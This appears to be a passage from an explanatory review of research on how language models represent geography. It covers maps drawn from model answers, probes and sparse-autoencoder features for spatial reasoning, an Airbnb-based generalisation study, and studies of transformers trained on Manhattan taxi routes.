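Researchers can also draw a map from a model's answers, without a probe. In *How does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger called henry asked various models whether points spread evenly over the globe were on land or water. If a model's token probabilities were available, henry compared those for "Land" and "Water". Otherwise, henry asked four times and counted the answers. Colouring each point by the result gives a world map. Willison (2025) briefly describes the method in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* and picks out the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results.

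These maps avoid the main weakness of a probe, since no one fits anything to the true coastlines. Few texts state whether a given point in the Australian desert is on land, so the model has to generalise from other coordinates. If it had memorised only the coordinates of cities, the map would show specks of land around them. Smaller models instead tended to produce large, smooth blobs. But accurate coastlines don't show that a model can place towns within a country.

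*GPT4GEO* (2023) describes a harder task in which GPT-4 had to list about 50 points, in clockwise order, around the outline of a country or continent. The outlines were generally close to the right area but often had the wrong shape, with crossing lines, and those of Africa were consistently inaccurate. GPT-4 did better at estimating elevations along lines through the Alps and northern Italy. Outlines are harder because each point has to fit with the ones before it.

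Decoupes and Guille drew the outline of France by connecting the coordinates that two Mistral models gave for towns near the border. The first release of Mistral-7B produced the worst distortions, mostly because it had difficulty with negative longitudes.

### Withholding parts of Los Angeles and London

Any answer a model gives about a real place might be recalled from its training text. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* separates recall from generalisation by controlling what the model learns about each location. The researchers took Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and used a language model to extract short remarks about location, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach." This produced more than 220,000 pairs of coordinates and remarks for each city. They then divided each city into a grid, with cells about 550 m across in Los Angeles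 and 1.2 km in London, and withheld every listing in a random fifth of the cells.

They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to write such remarks for a given location. The results therefore show what a model can learn from data of this kind, not what ordinary training produces. The researchers gave the models locations in five forms:

- the number of the grid cell
- a geohash, a short code in which nearby places usually share their first characters
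- coordinates written as text
- a list of 144 numbers that changes smoothly with location, which a small added module converts into a vector that takes the place of a token's embedding
- text coordinates followed by this smooth vector.

The scores below are for Qwen3.5-9B. They measure how similar in meaning the generated remarks are to the real ones, and higher is better.

| Location given as | Los Angeles, training locations | Los Angeles, withheld cells | London, training locations | London, withheld cells |
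|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number | 0.5593 | 0.4929 | 0.5694 | 0.5242 |
| Geohash | 0.5588 | 0.5385 | 0.5822 | 0.5425 |
| Text | 0.5623 | 0.5345 | 0.5849 | 0.5580 |
| Smooth vector | 0.5536 | 0.5432 | 0.5771 | 0.5607 |
| Text and smooth vector | 0.5565 | 0.5441 | 0.5795 | 0.5613 |

Text coordinates worked best for recall. The smooth vector, alone or with text, worked best in withheld cells, though the differences are small. Cell numbers worked well for recall but generalised little, because you cannot tell from an unseen cell's number which cells are next to it.

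Copying the remarks from the four nearest training locations scored 0.5213 in Los Angeles and 0.5306 in London. Models given any form of input except cell numbers scored higher, so they had learned something about how descriptions vary across a city. Copying became much less accurate beyond about 200 m from the nearest training location, while the models' scores fell more gradually.

The test is fairly easy, though. It withholds a random fifth of the cells, and most of these border training cells, so a model can usually interpolate. The Llama-2 probes also performed better on withheld countries than on withheld continents, where they could not interpolate.

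Before this training, the models scored about the same as remarks drawn at random from the listings, which the researchers take as a sign that the models knew little about either city. Part of the low score may come from style, because a random remark reads like a phrase from an Airbnb listing, while a model without this training may describe the right neighbourhood in different words.

The researchers gave each model remarks and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict each remark's location from the model's hidden states. Training the language models on the listings reduced the probe's error with every form of input. Models trained with the smooth vector did about as well as those trained with text coordinates, or better, although they had never received the coordinates as digits. But the probe's test remarks came from cells that the language models had trained on, so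 its accuracy could be due to memorization alone.

In another test, the researchers gave each model only a location, sorted the resulting activations into ten groups by similarity, and coloured a map by group. The groups formed compact districts when the location was given as a smooth vector, and were more fragmented when it was given as text coordinates. The compact districts are weak evidence that the model had organised space by itself, because neighbouring locations already have similar smooth vectors. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a rough world map from an untrained network that had received coordinates. Feeding the smooth vector to a model that had not trained on the listings would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

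### One map or several

If a model had a single internal map, questions about distance, direction and routes might all depend on it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* looks for shared spatial features with three families of puzzles about abstract objects and moves:

- Relations: the prompt states facts like "D is behind C" and asks how two other objects lie relative to each other.
- Turns: the prompt gives a starting direction and a series of turns, and asks for the final direction.
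- Moves: the prompt gives a series of steps, rotations and reflections from a starting point, and asks for the final position.

The models had to choose from four options in a single token, with no room for written working. These are the English results for the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B:

| Puzzles | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Probe R², Qwen | Probe R², Llama |
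|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Turns | 28% | 2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Moves | 62% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders at the layer where the probe did best for each family. They measured each feature's contribution by attribution, which multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Only 3% to 5% of the features were spatially selective, and the overlap between families was 12% to 18%. They concluded that the models have separate fragments of spatial ability, unlike the shared cognitive maps of humans and animals.

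An overlap of 12% to 18% is low, but higher than chance. If each family were a random 4% of the same set of features, only about 4% of one family's features would also belong to another's. The comparison is uncertain, because features from autoencoders trained at different layers don't correspond one to one, and the paper does not explain how it matched them.

The features' importance is also uncertain. Removing the strongest ones reportedly lowered accuracy by 29% for turns and 14.5% for moves. But Qwen's accuracy on turns never exceeded 28% in the three languages tested, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the probe had found no direction in the activations.

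The model could still have a shared map of real places despite the low overlap on these puzzles. The puzzles require it to build a new layout from the prompt, whereas it learned the location of Lyon in training. The model could also use the same stored locations for questions about distance and direction, but process them with different features. The Llama-2 probes were about equally accurate whatever question came before the place name, as expected if the model stores each location once. Shifting the internal position of Orléans, as proposed earlier, would test this more directly.

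### Poor answers despite a good internal map

In the puzzle results, Llama's probes did as well as Qwen's, but Llama answered only 2% to 4% of the puzzles correctly. That is far below chance, so it probably failed to produce a valid letter in most cases. The low score would then reflect trouble with the answer format more than a lack of spatial ability.

GPSBench contains a similar case, an odd-one-out task in which four cities are on one continent and the fifth is on another. Qwen3-30B scored 99.7% at grouping cities by continent or country but found the odd one out only 8.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Extra training on the benchmark's tasks raised its odd-one-out accuracy to 64.6%. The model probably already encoded the cities' continents but did not use that information to answer the question.

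In the most detailed example, Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes, written as sequences of turns, instead of on prose. They reconstructed a street map from the routes the models generated. The map contained streets with physically impossible orientations, although the best model's turns were legal 99% of the time. A map reconstructed from real routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the true one. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

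Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete street map inside one of these models. From the activations at layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also inserted the feature for one intersection and gave the model a move. For 76.6% of the streets tested, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

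The model's 4,516 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so their directions overlap. When the taxi is still far from its destination on a long route, which is rare in the training data, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the model can treat another intersection as the current one. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the route test and found an illegal move in 8.5% of routes, although they could still read the taxi's correct position from the activations 99% of the time. Removing the interference from other intersections reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

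The model also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Making legal turns and finding a route therefore depend on different parts of the activations.

This map is closer to a network of connections than to a set of coordinates. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, as do nearby intersections, to a lesser extent. Language models learn about places differently and may fail for other reasons. Still, the example shows that a map reconstructed from a model's answers can look incoherent even when the model's internal map is accurate.

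### Good answers without a map

A model can calculate a distance from memorised coordinates if it writes out the steps. Suppose it recalls that Paris is at 48.9° N, 2.4° E and Lyon at 45.8° N, 4.8° E. The difference in latitude is 3.1 degrees, or about 344 km. A degree of longitude is about 75 km at this latitude, so the difference of 2.4 degrees is about 180 km. The distance is √(344² + 180²), or roughly 390 km, which is correct. This calculation needs four numbers and a formula, and the model's activations for Paris and Lyon don't have to be arranged like a map. Without writing out the steps, Llama 3 8B could state most latitudes but did little better than chance at comparing them.

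Memorised coordinates can also be far more precise than a probe's predictions. In *The World As Large Language Models See It (2025)*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly estimated the coordinates of a landmark in Innsbruck, with typical errors of about 300 m. Gemini's answers varied by less than 20 m in each direction, but on average they were 316 m too far north. Answers clustered this tightly around the wrong point suggest that Gemini had memorised the coordinates. The probe on Llama-2-7B, an older and smaller model, had a median error of about 760 km.

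Decoupes and Guille come closest to comparing internal maps with answers for the same places. They tested 1,000 French towns, using both probes and the coordinates the models wrote. The two measures did not always agree. Among the larger models, base versions mostly wrote more accurate coordinates than instruction-following ones, but the probes generally showed no significant difference between the versions in the Mistral and Qwen families.

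Decoupes and Guille report the probe's errors and the errors in the model's written answers separately, but don't compare them town by town. Such a comparison should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size, because both errors are likely to be larger for obscure towns. If the probe and the written answer both put Brest too far south, and their errors also share a direction for most other towns, both probably draw on the same internal location. If the answers come from memorised coordinates stored elsewhere, the directions of the two errors should be largely unrelated.
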